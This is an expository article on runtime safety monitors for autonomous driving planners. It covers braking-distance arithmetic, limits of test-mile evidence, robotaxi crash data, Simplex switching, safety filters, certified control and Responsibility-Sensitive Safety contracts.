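# Runtime safety monitors for autonomous driving planners and the inductive proofs behind them

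## Driving planners and why their safety is hard to establish

An autonomous vehicle's planner is the software that chooses its next trajectory or control command. Many planners today are large neural networks trained on recorded driving and simulation, and nobody knows how to prove that such a network will always choose a safe action. A runtime safety monitor is a second, much simpler component that checks the planner's output while the vehicle drives and can block, correct or replace it. Research on these monitors draws on control theory, traffic engineering and mathematical logic, and aims to prove that the vehicle obeys a stated safety rule whatever the planner proposes. Researchers call the vehicle carrying the monitor the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other road users.

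### One cycle, from sensors to brakes

Driving software runs in cycles of fixed length Δt. In each cycle, it senses the surroundings, plans a movement, checks the plan if there is a monitor, and acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. The next cycle starts from wherever the vehicle and the traffic are at the end of the last one.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, outlines its own system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One network combines camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings over time into a set of objects and labels, along with richer numerical summaries for later networks. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, adds judgements about meaning, such as that a physically clear lane may still be a bad place to drive when a vehicle is on fire ahead. A decoder network uses both outputs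 to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the ego vehicle. A separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories.

A trajectory is a list of positions for the next few seconds, each with its time. A controller, usually a conventional program, works out the steering and braking needed to follow it. Some planners skip this step and output steering and throttle commands directly, as the early camera-to-steering networks did. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned planners, finds that trajectories have become the dominant output in research. One reason is that engineers can check a trajectory for collisions, comfort and departures from the drivable area before the vehicle moves. A steering command alone is harder to assess, because its effect depends on the vehicle's state and on the controller.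 A monitor can check several seconds of planned movement in a trajectory, but a command covers only one cycle, so the monitor must also work out what the vehicle could still do afterwards.

Guan and colleagues also describe why learned planners go wrong. Most of them learn by imitating expert drivers, so their training data consist of situations that experts get into. A small error takes the vehicle into a slightly unusual situation, where the planner's next output is worse because it has seen few similar examples. The errors compound until the vehicle leaves its route or hits something. Newer planners that generate many candidate trajectories avoid some of the problems of copying a single human path, but they can also produce unsafe trajectories that look plausible.

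Physics limits how quickly the vehicle can undo a bad choice. The braking distance B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v. At a constant deceleration b, stopping takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives

B(v) = v²/2b.

A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² stops in 4 seconds and 40 metres. On a slippery road that allows half the deceleration, it needs 80 metres, and doubling the speed multiplies the distance by four. If a planning cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres per cycle at 20 m/s but needs forty cycles to stop, so a planner can make a crash unavoidable seconds before it happens. Checking for collisions only within the present cycle is therefore too late, and a safety check has to establish that the car could still stop afterwards.

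### Correct code, bad decision

A vehicle can crash because a memory chip fails or a bug makes the braking routine return the wrong number. Engineers call protection against such faults functional safety. The car industry's standard for it, ISO 26262, sets targets for hardware failure rates and prescribes a process for writing and testing software.

A vehicle can also crash when every part works, for example because the planner pulled out into a gap that was too short. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) called the safety of the vehicle's decisions nominal safety and noted that no standard for it existed at the time. The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Their paper introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model of safe distances and required responses.

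The distinction is sharper for learned planners, because the code that runs a network can be flawless while the learned weights produce a bad decision. A reviewer will not find the problem by reading the weights. Functional safety remains necessary, but more of it does not correct bad driving decisions.

### The argument from test miles

The obvious way to gain confidence in a planner that nobody can verify is to drive it a long way and count the accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated how long a way that would be. Suppose the vehicle has an accident with probability p in each hour, independently of the other hours, and testers drive it for 1/p hours. The chance that they see no accident is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 1/p times. For p below 0.1 the inequality 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) holds, and therefore

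(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e^(−2) ≈ 0.135.

On average, the dangerous vehicle has no accidents in at least 13 of every 100 such test campaigns, and its testers then cannot tell it from a vehicle that never has accidents. This bound is cautious, since for small p the true value is close to e^(−1), or 37 per cent. To reduce the chance of a false pass to 5 per cent, testers need about 3/p hours without an accident.

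The paper puts the probability of a fatal accident with a human driver at 10⁻⁶ per hour. Testing a planner against a rate of p per hour takes 1/p hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is 30 million miles, which would only support a claim that the machine is as good as a person. The paper assumes society would demand a rate a thousand times lower, 10⁻⁹ per hour, a target based on airbags and aviation. This raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software restarts the count, since the new version may fail where the old one did not. Some miles are also weaker evidence than others, because a company can accumulate them on empty roads.

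Shortcuts for assessing a planner's safety also have weaknesses. Testers can count disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over, which happen far more often than crashes. But near misses on easy roads may have little to do with crashes in rare, hard situations. Testers can also run the planner through a catalogue of scenarios, but developers may then tune the planner to those scenarios.

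Simulation supplies miles easily, but someone has to show that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. A simulator might predict one planner's accident rate to within one in a billion. If engineers then replace the planner, the new one might, with probability 10⁻⁸, make an odd move that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. A simulator that doesn't model that confusion will miss the crash, however accurate it was with the old planner. This objection dates from 2017, and simulators have improved since. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle instead of replaying a recording. This makes simulation much better at finding rare events, but the objection was about whether simulated people react as real ones do.

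### What robotaxi fleets have shown since

The RSS calculation is nine years old and needs newer inputs. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Its projection for the first quarter of 2026 is 0.99, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). These rates amount to one death per roughly 90 to 100 million miles. The RSS calculation used a human rate about three times as high, so on US figures the distance needed to show a match with human drivers is about three times the original estimate.

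Waymo reports 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. This is about nine times 30 million miles, but less than one per cent of 30 billion. A fleet that drove ten million miles a week would take almost sixty years to reach 30 billion.

Waymo compares its crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the areas where it operates. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, against 0.21. These reductions of 82 and 95 per cent are statistically significant.

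Researchers outside the company have also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarises a study of crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024. The institute's staff counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in the small Austin sample the rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers. In the study, *Rise of the machines*, Eric Teoh and his co-workers limit the result to the driverless vehicles they examined. They could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

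The pessimism of 2017 has not held up for injury crashes, which happen often enough for a large fleet to show a difference within a few years. Deaths are too rare for that. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles of ordinary driving, and a fleet no safer than average would have about a one in twenty chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and groups them with serious injuries. It is reasonable to expect that a fleet with 95 per cent fewer serious crashes also kills fewer people, but this is an extrapolation, and there is far too little data to test the 10⁻⁹ target.

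Where and how the fleet drives also limits the comparison. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far, and cities with hardly any snow. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people are at risk of injury in those cars. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle have also fallen by 82 per cent, which seems to resolve most of the concern about empty miles.

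The data has two more important limits as proof that a planner is safe. First, the figures pool all the software releases that have driven these miles. Waymo points out that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research, and it works for measuring how the fleet has affected crash rates so far. It doesn't establish that a new release is safe, and for that the company relies on a separate review before deployment. Second, the record covers the whole system, including the onboard validation layer and the remote staff whom the vehicle can contact for help, so it doesn't show how the planner would have driven alone.

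### Proving a small component instead

Runtime monitors let engineers leave the planner unproved, however large and opaque it is, and prove only a small component that limits it. The monitor allows an action only if the vehicle will still have a safe way out afterwards, typically braking to a stop. If the vehicle starts in a safe state, and every cycle that begins in a safe state also ends in one, then by induction the vehicle stays safe for as long as it drives. Engineers can therefore argue about a single cycle instead of counting test miles. They can also retrain the planner every week without changing the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the planner works.

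The guarantee still depends on a trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for it to hold. This base excludes the planner but includes the monitor, the sensors and software that supply the positions of other vehicles, the computer that runs the check, and the brakes. The proof therefore assumes the functional safety of these components. It also assumes that the physical constants are correct. For example, a monitor that allows 40 metres for stopping from 20 m/s will brake too late on a road where the car needs 80.

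The industry is divided over whether to put a separate check around the planner. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors add risk by relying increasingly on single end-to-end AI systems. Waymo has an obvious interest in the comparison, but its own vehicles do carry a separate check, a validation layer that it says tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws and acts as a hard backstop. Waymo also says the layer is AI-based and uses reinforcement learning among other techniques, but offers no proof about it. A learned check puts a learned component in the trusted base, which brings back the difficulty the check was meant to remove. Monitors with a proof rely instead on a few explicit conditions, often inequalities built from B(v), which a mathematician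 or a proof-checking program can go through line by line.

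## What a safety monitor is and what it may do

A component that checks a planner can have up to four powers. It can raise an alarm without changing how the vehicle drives. It can veto a plan, which helps only if something else is ready to drive in the next cycle. It can correct a plan, usually by changing as little as possible. It can also take over and drive until the danger has passed. Computer scientists call the first runtime verification and the other three runtime enforcement, though many papers use "monitor" for a component that does either. It is clearer to use "monitor" only for a component that can change what the vehicle does, and "alarm" for one that can only warn.

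This distinction matters for proofs because a component with no influence on a vehicle's movement cannot ensure that the vehicle never leaves its safe states. If a human driver or another program responds to an alarm, the guarantee depends on how quickly and how well they respond.

### An alarm that compares plans with reasons

Some recent driving models output a trajectory along with a short explanation of the planned maneuver. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) treated the explanation as a specification for the trajectory. If the explanation describes a nudge to the left but the trajectory doesn't move left, something has gone wrong inside the model. They collected 150 explanations and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model made by NVIDIA, and built a checker to find mismatches.

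An explanation has to be right before it can serve as a specification. The researchers rejected 50 of the 150 explanations by hand, mostly because the text relied on things the cameras did not show, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. For the other 100, a language model judged whether the trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre. Raw coordinates misled the model because a car following a right-hand bend appears to be moving right, so the best version also gave the model the car's offset from the centre of its lane. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, this version found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs.

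That makes the checker a useful fault detector but a weaker guide to danger. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and the checker flagged seven of them, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. In the other two unsafe cases, the model carried out the manoeuvre it had announced, but did so dangerously, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them. The samples are small, and Yu and colleagues tested only on recorded pairs, so nobody knows yet whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. Speed is also a problem, because Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second and one of the language models took almost four seconds per verdict. A model that outputs only probabilities came close to keeping up.

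If engineers connected this checker to the brakes and gave it a veto, it would count as a monitor, but it still would not guarantee physical safety. Its rule, that a plan must match its explanation, contains no distances, speeds or other road users, so a proof that the rule held in every cycle would not show that the vehicle avoids collisions. A safety guarantee needs both power over the controls and a rule about the physical state of the vehicle and its surroundings.

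### Simplex: two controllers and a switch

The best-known design that can take over control is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his co-workers developed for control systems in general. It has three parts. The advanced controller, which in a self-driving car is the planner, performs well but is unverified. The baseline controller is simple enough to verify and does something modest, such as braking in its lane. A decision module chooses which of the two controls the vehicle. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a related design in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex modern controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

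The designer defines the safe region as the set of states without a collision or other unacceptable outcome. The recovery region is the smaller set of safe states from which the baseline controller can always keep the vehicle in the safe region. The decision module lets the planner control the vehicle inside the recovery region and switches to the baseline controller at that region's boundary.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle at distance d shows why the boundary has to be there. Every state with d > 0 is safe, including one where the car is a metre from the obstacle at motorway speed. Switching at that point would be useless. The recovery region contains only the states where d is at least the braking distance B(v). Because the decision module runs once per cycle, it also has to look one cycle ahead. If the planner proposes an acceleration a for the next Δt seconds, the module may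 accept it only if the car could still stop afterwards:

vΔt + ½aΔt² + (v + aΔt)²/2b ≤ d.

The first two terms give the distance the car covers during the cycle, and the third gives its braking distance from the new speed. For a car at 20 m/s with brakes that achieve 5 m/s², a 0.1-second cycle and a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², the left side is 42.8 metres. The module must switch if the obstacle is closer than that.

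If the designer forgot the look-ahead and compared d with the current braking distance of 40 metres, the module would let the planner accelerate at 41 metres. One cycle later, the car would be 39 metres from the obstacle and need 40.8 metres to stop. The baseline controller would then brake as its designers had proved, but the car would still hit the obstacle at about 15 km/h because the proof covers only the recovery region, which the car has already left. Real brakes also take time to build up pressure, and at this speed a delay of 0.3 seconds adds another 6 metres to the stopping distance.

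Descriptions of Simplex often explain the switch to the baseline controller but not the switch back to the planner. The monitor can safely return control to the planner for another cycle if the planner's latest proposal satisfies the same inequality. But with this rule alone, a car near the boundary could alternate between hard braking and acceleration several times a second. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning to the planner than for leaving it, such as a few extra metres of margin or a minimum time under the baseline controller.

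*Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a much stricter rule. The checking system can switch to a more cautious trajectory at any time, but it does not return to a less cautious one until it receives a release signal, for example from a remote operator. This prevents rapid switching, but it can leave a car standing in traffic until the signal arrives. The rule therefore puts safety ahead of progress, the property that the vehicle keeps moving towards its goal.

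### Correcting one command at a time

Simplex replaces the planner's whole plan with the baseline controller's, even when a small change would have been enough. Shields and safety filters replace only the offending command. "Shield" comes mostly from research on reinforcement learning, where the planner often picks from a finite list of actions and the shield removes or swaps the unsafe ones. "Safety filter" comes from control theory, where commands are continuous. If the planner proposes the command u₀, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

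minimise |u − u₀| over all commands u that leave the vehicle in the recovery region.

If u₀ itself qualifies, the answer is u₀ and the filter changes nothing.

If the obstacle in the braking example is 42.4 metres away, the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² fails the inequality. A Simplex module would apply the full 5 m/s² of braking, whereas a filter would reduce the acceleration to just under 1 m/s². The filter's response leaves the car exactly on the boundary of the recovery region, so only full braking will pass in the next cycle. The filter has therefore postponed the hard braking by a tenth of a second, which is useful if the obstacle is a car starting to pull away but not if it is a wall. A designer who wants smoother behaviour has to make the filter act earlier, for instance by using a smaller value of b in the inequality than the brakes can achieve.

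NVIDIA's Safety Force Field (SFF) applies the same idea to steering and braking together. Ng's *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field* explains that SFF supervises a human or automated driver, blocks unsafe controls and substitutes the combination of braking and steering that changes the original plan least. The replacement must be at least as safe as a safety procedure fixed in advance, such as braking to a stop. The car may therefore steer onto a drivable shoulder when braking hard in its lane is not a valid option.

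In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer that can suppress or delay commands in a stream, or insert its own. They write the safety rule as a hybrid automaton, a model with a few discrete modes, such as accelerating or cruising. Each mode has differential equations for the movement, a condition for staying in the mode and conditions for leaving it.

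In a cruise-control example, a car travels at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind another that holds a steady 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 metres away. After one second, a faulty controller issues a command to accelerate. The automaton permits this only when the gap exceeds 100 metres, so the enforcer delays the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap passes that threshold. At 5.22 seconds the gap has shrunk back to 100 metres, and the enforcer inserts a command to cruise. At 9 seconds it suppresses another command to accelerate, and at 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to decelerate. Without these changes, the gap falls below 10 metres. The controller issues commands only once a second, but the enforcer calculates how the cars move in between and can act at any moment. Its average response time was under 5 milliseconds.

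This enforcer's definition makes minimal correction precise. Soundness requires that the edited command stream always satisfies the safety rule. Transparency requires the enforcer to pass on every command that would keep the rule satisfied, and to insert nothing while the rule holds without its help. The enforcer must also respond at once, and it cannot take back a command it has sent because the car has already acted on it.

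No enforcer can do this for every rule. Sarwar and colleagues call a rule enforceable if, from every state that satisfies it, some action leads to another state that satisfies it. As printed, this condition is too weak. The "stutter" action, which continues the previous command, is available in every state and changes nothing at that instant, so a car about to cross the 10-metre limit at high speed would meet the condition. The action has to keep the rule satisfied as time passes, so the recovery region is needed here too. In their example, the researchers define it by hand, using a curve that gives the highest speed at each distance from which the car can still brake in time. The car ahead never brakes in their test, so the example leaves out the most important case for a car-following monitor.

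### Certified control

All these designs check a plan against a description of the surroundings. In Simplex, the baseline controller and the decision module receive that description from the vehicle's perception software. If the software misses a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a plan to drive through the spot where the pedestrian is standing.

Chow and Richmond's team, which included Daniel Jackson of MIT and researchers at the Toyota Research Institute, starts from this weakness. They want a monitor to have three properties:

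- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Honest:** it intervenes only when the planner's action would be a safety risk.
- **Sound:** it keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions, and does more than soften collisions it could have prevented.

Soundness, honesty and verifiability are each easy to achieve alone. For example, a monitor can be sound by never letting the car move, or honest by never intervening. Chow and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor cannot have all three properties, because being both honest and sound requires perceiving the road well, and software that does this is too complicated to verify. Automatic emergency braking uses a simple radar check but may brake too late, so it is not sound. The RSS safe-distance rules can be honest and sound, but they rely on the car's full perception system,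 so they are not verifiable.

Snow illustrates the conflict. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when more than 10 per cent of lidar points lie close to the car. It will miss a motorcycle that fills less of the view, but a much lower threshold will make it brake for snowflakes. The monitor could filter out the snow first, but that would add the kind of complexity that makes verification hard.

A monitor's honesty affects safety as well as comfort, because needless braking can cause crashes. A chronology on file with NHTSA describes two collisions in April 2024 in which a Zoox test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard and a motorcycle rear-ended it. In one case the software had wrongly predicted a collision. The chronology attributes the braking to Zoox's driving software without identifying the component, so a monitor may not have been involved. A dishonest monitor would still create the same hazard.

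Certified control moves the difficult work out of the monitor. The planner and its perception software must submit a certificate with every proposed action, containing sensor readings that support the claim that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the planner can choose which readings to include but cannot invent any. The monitor only checks the certificate, since checking a solution can be far easier than finding one.

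For driving straight ahead, the certificate consists of lidar points. A reflection from 60 metres away is evidence that the beam travelled 60 metres without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, span the whole lane and leave no gap wider than a set limit. The planner can use any algorithm to filter out snow. If it also wrongly discards the points on a fallen branch, it leaves too wide a gap between the remaining points, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

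The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor accepted certificates with the snow removed, and rejected them when the team made the planner ignore the cables. It had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 in the software that produced the certificates. The settings were coarse. At 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, the check rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide, which covers a car but not a motorcycle. A finer check needs more points and takes longer.

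Certificates remove the perception software from the trusted base but leave the monitor, the sensors and the vehicle's controls in it. The base also includes the argument, made at design time, that this kind of evidence implies safety. That argument is incomplete for the lidar certificate, because a car may be about to enter the lane from the side even if the lane is empty now. Chow and colleagues suggest adding conditions such as those of RSS for crossing traffic, but the monitor would then need evidence about how other vehicles are moving.

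Certificates are less convincing for lane markings, whose meaning is a social convention. The team's camera monitor checked that the proposed lane lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the signed image. It caught real errors in openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected valid lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars. A second version used lidar to confirm that the lines lay on the road and not on a barrier, but it relied on the planner's calculation of where the ground was.

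These rejections expose a weakness in the argument, because the monitor intervenes whenever the planner fails to produce adequate evidence, even when the road is safe. The monitor's honesty therefore depends on the planner, which nobody has verified. A bad planner cannot easily get false evidence past the monitor, but it can make the car brake for no reason. This is still better than trusting the perception software outright, because a perception error now tends to cause an unnecessary stop rather than a possible collision. But certified control has not shown that one small component can be verifiable, honest and sound on its own.

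### What companies have put on the road

NVIDIA says its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI stack for the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. The product is a level 2 driver-assistance system, so a human must supervise it at all times and is a further fallback. The safety stack builds on Halos, the company's wider safety programme. NVIDIA's (2025) overview of Halos shows a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan, next to a modular stack of perception, prediction and planning. This resembles Simplex, but neither the overview nor NVIDIA's description of the CLA software includes a proof or gives the conditions for switching to the fallback and back.

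Zoox's cars have no human driver to take over. Its published safety case (Zoox, 2026) describes an extra collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to examine the main system's trajectory and decide whether to intervene. Separate perception directly addresses the objection to Simplex, but it makes the checker more complicated. The company's patent application describes how such a checker might work, although it isn't evidence of what the cars do. The main system sends two trajectories, its preferred one and a contingency such as a gentle stop. The second system checks whether each is recent, matches the vehicle's position, respects its steering and acceleration limits and avoids the predicted paths of other objects. It uses the preferred trajectory if that passes, otherwise the contingency, otherwise one of its own, and it brakes as hard as possible if none passes.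 If a predicted collision is still far enough away, it only warns the main system, which can then change its plan. The design therefore uses all four powers, depending on how much time is left.

The application, which continues one from 2018, allows for a second system without any AI techniques, partly because such a system would be easier to verify. Zoox's current system does use AI, according to its job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026), which describes perception for the collision avoidance system as a combination of geometric algorithms and deep learning. Chow's team predicted this trade-off, in which better perception makes the monitor more accurate and more sound but harder to verify.

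Zoox supports its safety case with statistical estimates of miles per collision, injury and death, based on simulation and road data. It clears a release only if these estimates are significantly better than a human benchmark. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) points out that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

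Waymo calls its AI-based validation layer independent, but the layer may not be fully separate from the planner. In Waymo's account of its foundation model, the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and validation can use the model's explicit representations of objects. If the layer relies on these outputs, one error in the model could affect both the plan and the check.

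None of these company documents contains a proof about the check in the car. The published proofs concern abstract models. Mobileye's paper on RSS includes one, and Ng refers readers to a white paper on SFF. NVIDIA's claim that SFF is provably safe holds if all road users comply with it and if perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins. NVIDIA's announcement for the CLA does not mention SFF, so the proof cannot be assumed to apply to that car. For a proof to apply to a car that does run SFF or RSS, someone would still have to show that the installed code implements the model and that the car's sensors and brakes meet the model's assumptions.

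## The safety contract: what is promised and what is assumed

Before engineers can apply a proof to a real car, they have to write down exactly what the car must do and what they assume about its surroundings. They usually write this as an assume-guarantee contract, a pair of conditions A/G on one component. Whenever the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption A, the component must satisfy the guarantee G. If A is false, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

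### A contract for one vehicle

Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give a short contract that covers one vehicle for one cycle. The vehicle starts the cycle with speed v and a free space f, the length of road ahead that a coordinator has allocated to it. During the cycle it travels a distance δ′, and it ends at speed v′. Leaving out a clause that keeps the vehicle on its route, the contract is:

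- **Assume:** v ≥ 0 and B(v) ≤ f.
- **Guarantee:** v′ ≥ 0, δ′ ≥ 0 and δ′ + B(v′) ≤ f.

In words, if the vehicle can stop within its free space when the cycle starts, it must still be able to stop within the remaining space when the cycle ends. The last inequality is the Simplex decision module's look-ahead check, with the free space replacing the distance to an obstacle.

A vehicle can always keep this contract by braking. If it decelerates at b for the whole cycle, it travels vΔt − ½bΔt², and its braking distance shrinks by the same amount. The sum δ′ + B(v′) then equals B(v), which is at most f by assumption.

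Often the vehicle does not need to brake. Bozga and Sifakis describe a controller with a one-second cycle and three options: brake at 3.4 m/s², hold the speed, or accelerate at 2.5 m/s². It picks the fastest option that satisfies the guarantee. At 10 m/s, braking requires 14.7 metres of free space, holding the speed requires 24.7 metres, and accelerating requires 34.2 metres, so with 30 metres free the controller holds the speed.

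The proof that this contract keeps vehicles apart uses only the planner's inputs, v and f, and its outputs, v′ and δ′. Engineers can therefore replace the planner, provided that a monitor computes δ′ + B(v′) for each proposal and brakes when the result exceeds f. They can't change the tyres as freely, because tyres affect the braking distance B, which is part of the contract. The contract doesn't require the car to make progress, so a car that stays parked satisfies it.

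On a public road, the ego vehicle has to work out for itself how much road it can count on, because no coordinator allocates free space. To do this, it needs assumptions about what other road users will do.

### Why no vehicle can promise to avoid every collision

No one can guarantee, without making assumptions, that a car in traffic will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time, and they show with one example that a car in traffic cannot restrict itself to such actions. In their example, the car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with other cars close in front, close behind and on both sides. Any of the four could drive into it at any moment, and no steering or braking command rules out a crash.

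A better planner would not prevent the crash, because the crash depends on what somebody else does. The car also cannot avoid being boxed in, since this will eventually happen on any busy road with three lanes. The researchers note that a car forbidden to enter this situation would have to stay in the parking lot, where another driver could still hit it.

### From "never in a collision" to "never the cause"

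Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take their substitute from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who had to allow for every conceivable action of other people could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do. RSS turns those assumptions into numbers. The argument then runs as follows:

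1. Other road users stay within stated limits. For example, the car ahead never brakes harder than a fixed rate.
2. The ego vehicle keeps its part. When a distance becomes unsafe under those limits, it makes the proper response, usually braking after no more than a fixed response time.
3. If the first two conditions hold, the ego vehicle does not collide with anyone. This is a mathematical claim, and the RSS paper proves it by induction.
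4. So if a collision happens although the ego vehicle kept its part, someone else exceeded a limit, and the ego vehicle did not cause the collision.

The first half of step 4 follows logically from step 3. The second half depends on how RSS defines responsibility: a road user is responsible for an accident if they failed to make the proper response. No theorem can establish that courts, or people in general, would assign blame in the same way. The RSS paper makes this agreement a design goal and supports it with examples.

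RSS also requires the ego vehicle to avoid a crash caused by another driver's failure to respond properly, even though it would not be to blame, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. To plan the evasive maneuver, it assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the current rate.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, object that "never cause" is too narrow, because RSS makes a car responsible only for collisions between itself and another car. A car that keeps braking for no reason may make the driver behind brake too, until a third car hits the second. The first car was not in the crash, but most people would say it contributed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote part of RSS in a deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, and derived that RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars.

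Their formula fits the example loosely. In their logic, a car "sees to" an event only if its action guarantees the event whatever everyone else does, and braking does not guarantee that the third driver will follow too closely. The example is still a fair criticism without the formula, because RSS limits how hard the first car may brake but not how often. The rule is pairwise so that a car can work out the braking each neighbour requires and apply the hardest. A duty to speed up for a fast car behind could conflict with the duty to brake for a slow one in front.

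### Four hard cases

The natural rule for a single lane, that whoever hits a car from behind is at fault, fails when two cars are climbing a hill and the front one stops, rolls backwards and hits the other. It also fails when a stationary car suddenly reverses fast into a parking space. RSS handles both cases by dropping the labels "front" and "rear" once two cars are moving towards each other. Both must then brake, and the safe distance must leave room for both to stop. The car going the wrong way along the lane must brake harder. If the ego vehicle has braked to a standstill in time and the other car still rolls into it, the ego vehicle has met its obligation.

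A sudden cut-in is harder, because either driver could be at fault for the cars ending up in the same positions. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and RSS assigns duties according to which of these distances became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise. If one swerves towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the swerving car must stop its sideways movement. The ego vehicle, driving straight, has no further duty unless the other car keeps coming and can be avoided safely. If the other car instead changes lanes well ahead and the ego vehicle then catches up with it, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last, so the ego vehicle must brake.

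Under RSS, the ego vehicle's duty to respond to a child hidden behind a parked van starts when the child becomes visible, since the vehicle doesn't know before then that anyone is there. Until that point, it may assume that hidden road users keep within speed limits set for them, and in this case that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it. If it had to assume that every hidden spot contained someone about to run out at any speed, it could hardly pass a parked vehicle.

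Suppose the child appears 12 metres ahead, and the car responds after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². From 31 km/h it stops in time. From 50 km/h it needs 26 metres and hits the child at about 43 km/h, yet under the RSS assumption it would have kept its contract. A contract can require the car to slow down on streets where children play, as many people would expect of a careful driver, but only if someone replaces the assumption with a stricter one for those streets.

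In the fourth case, the ego vehicle follows another car on a motorway at 30 m/s. That car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle. The ego vehicle would have had to stay 45 metres behind to be sure of stopping, even with very strong braking of 10 m/s², and motorway drivers often keep much less. RSS lets it assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the ego vehicle hits the stationary one, it has still followed the rules. The swerving car has not, but it wasn't in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such an accident may have no clearly responsible party.

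### The numbers in the contract

The contract for following another car needs at least three numbers: the ego vehicle's response time, the weakest braking it can rely on from its own brakes, and the strongest braking it expects from the car ahead. RSS adds a fourth, the most the ego vehicle might accelerate before it responds. Engineers can measure the response time and their own vehicle's brakes, but they have to choose a value for the strongest braking of other cars because they cannot know the brakes of every car the vehicle might follow. That choice largely determines how cautiously the vehicle drives.

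Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The ego vehicle holds its speed for a half-second response time, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after a total of 90 metres. It needs a gap of 90 metres minus the stopping distance of the car ahead. The last column assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap.

| Strongest braking assumed of the car ahead | It stops in | Gap needed | Cars per lane per hour |
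|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56 m | 34 m | about 2,800 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 45 m | about 2,200 |
| No limit | 0 m | 90 m | about 1,100 |

If the contract assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, the ego vehicle must leave enough room to stop even if that car stops instantly, and the road carries half as many cars as it does with an assumed limit of 10 m/s². With an assumed limit of 8 m/s², traffic flows well, but the gap is 11 metres too short if the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s².

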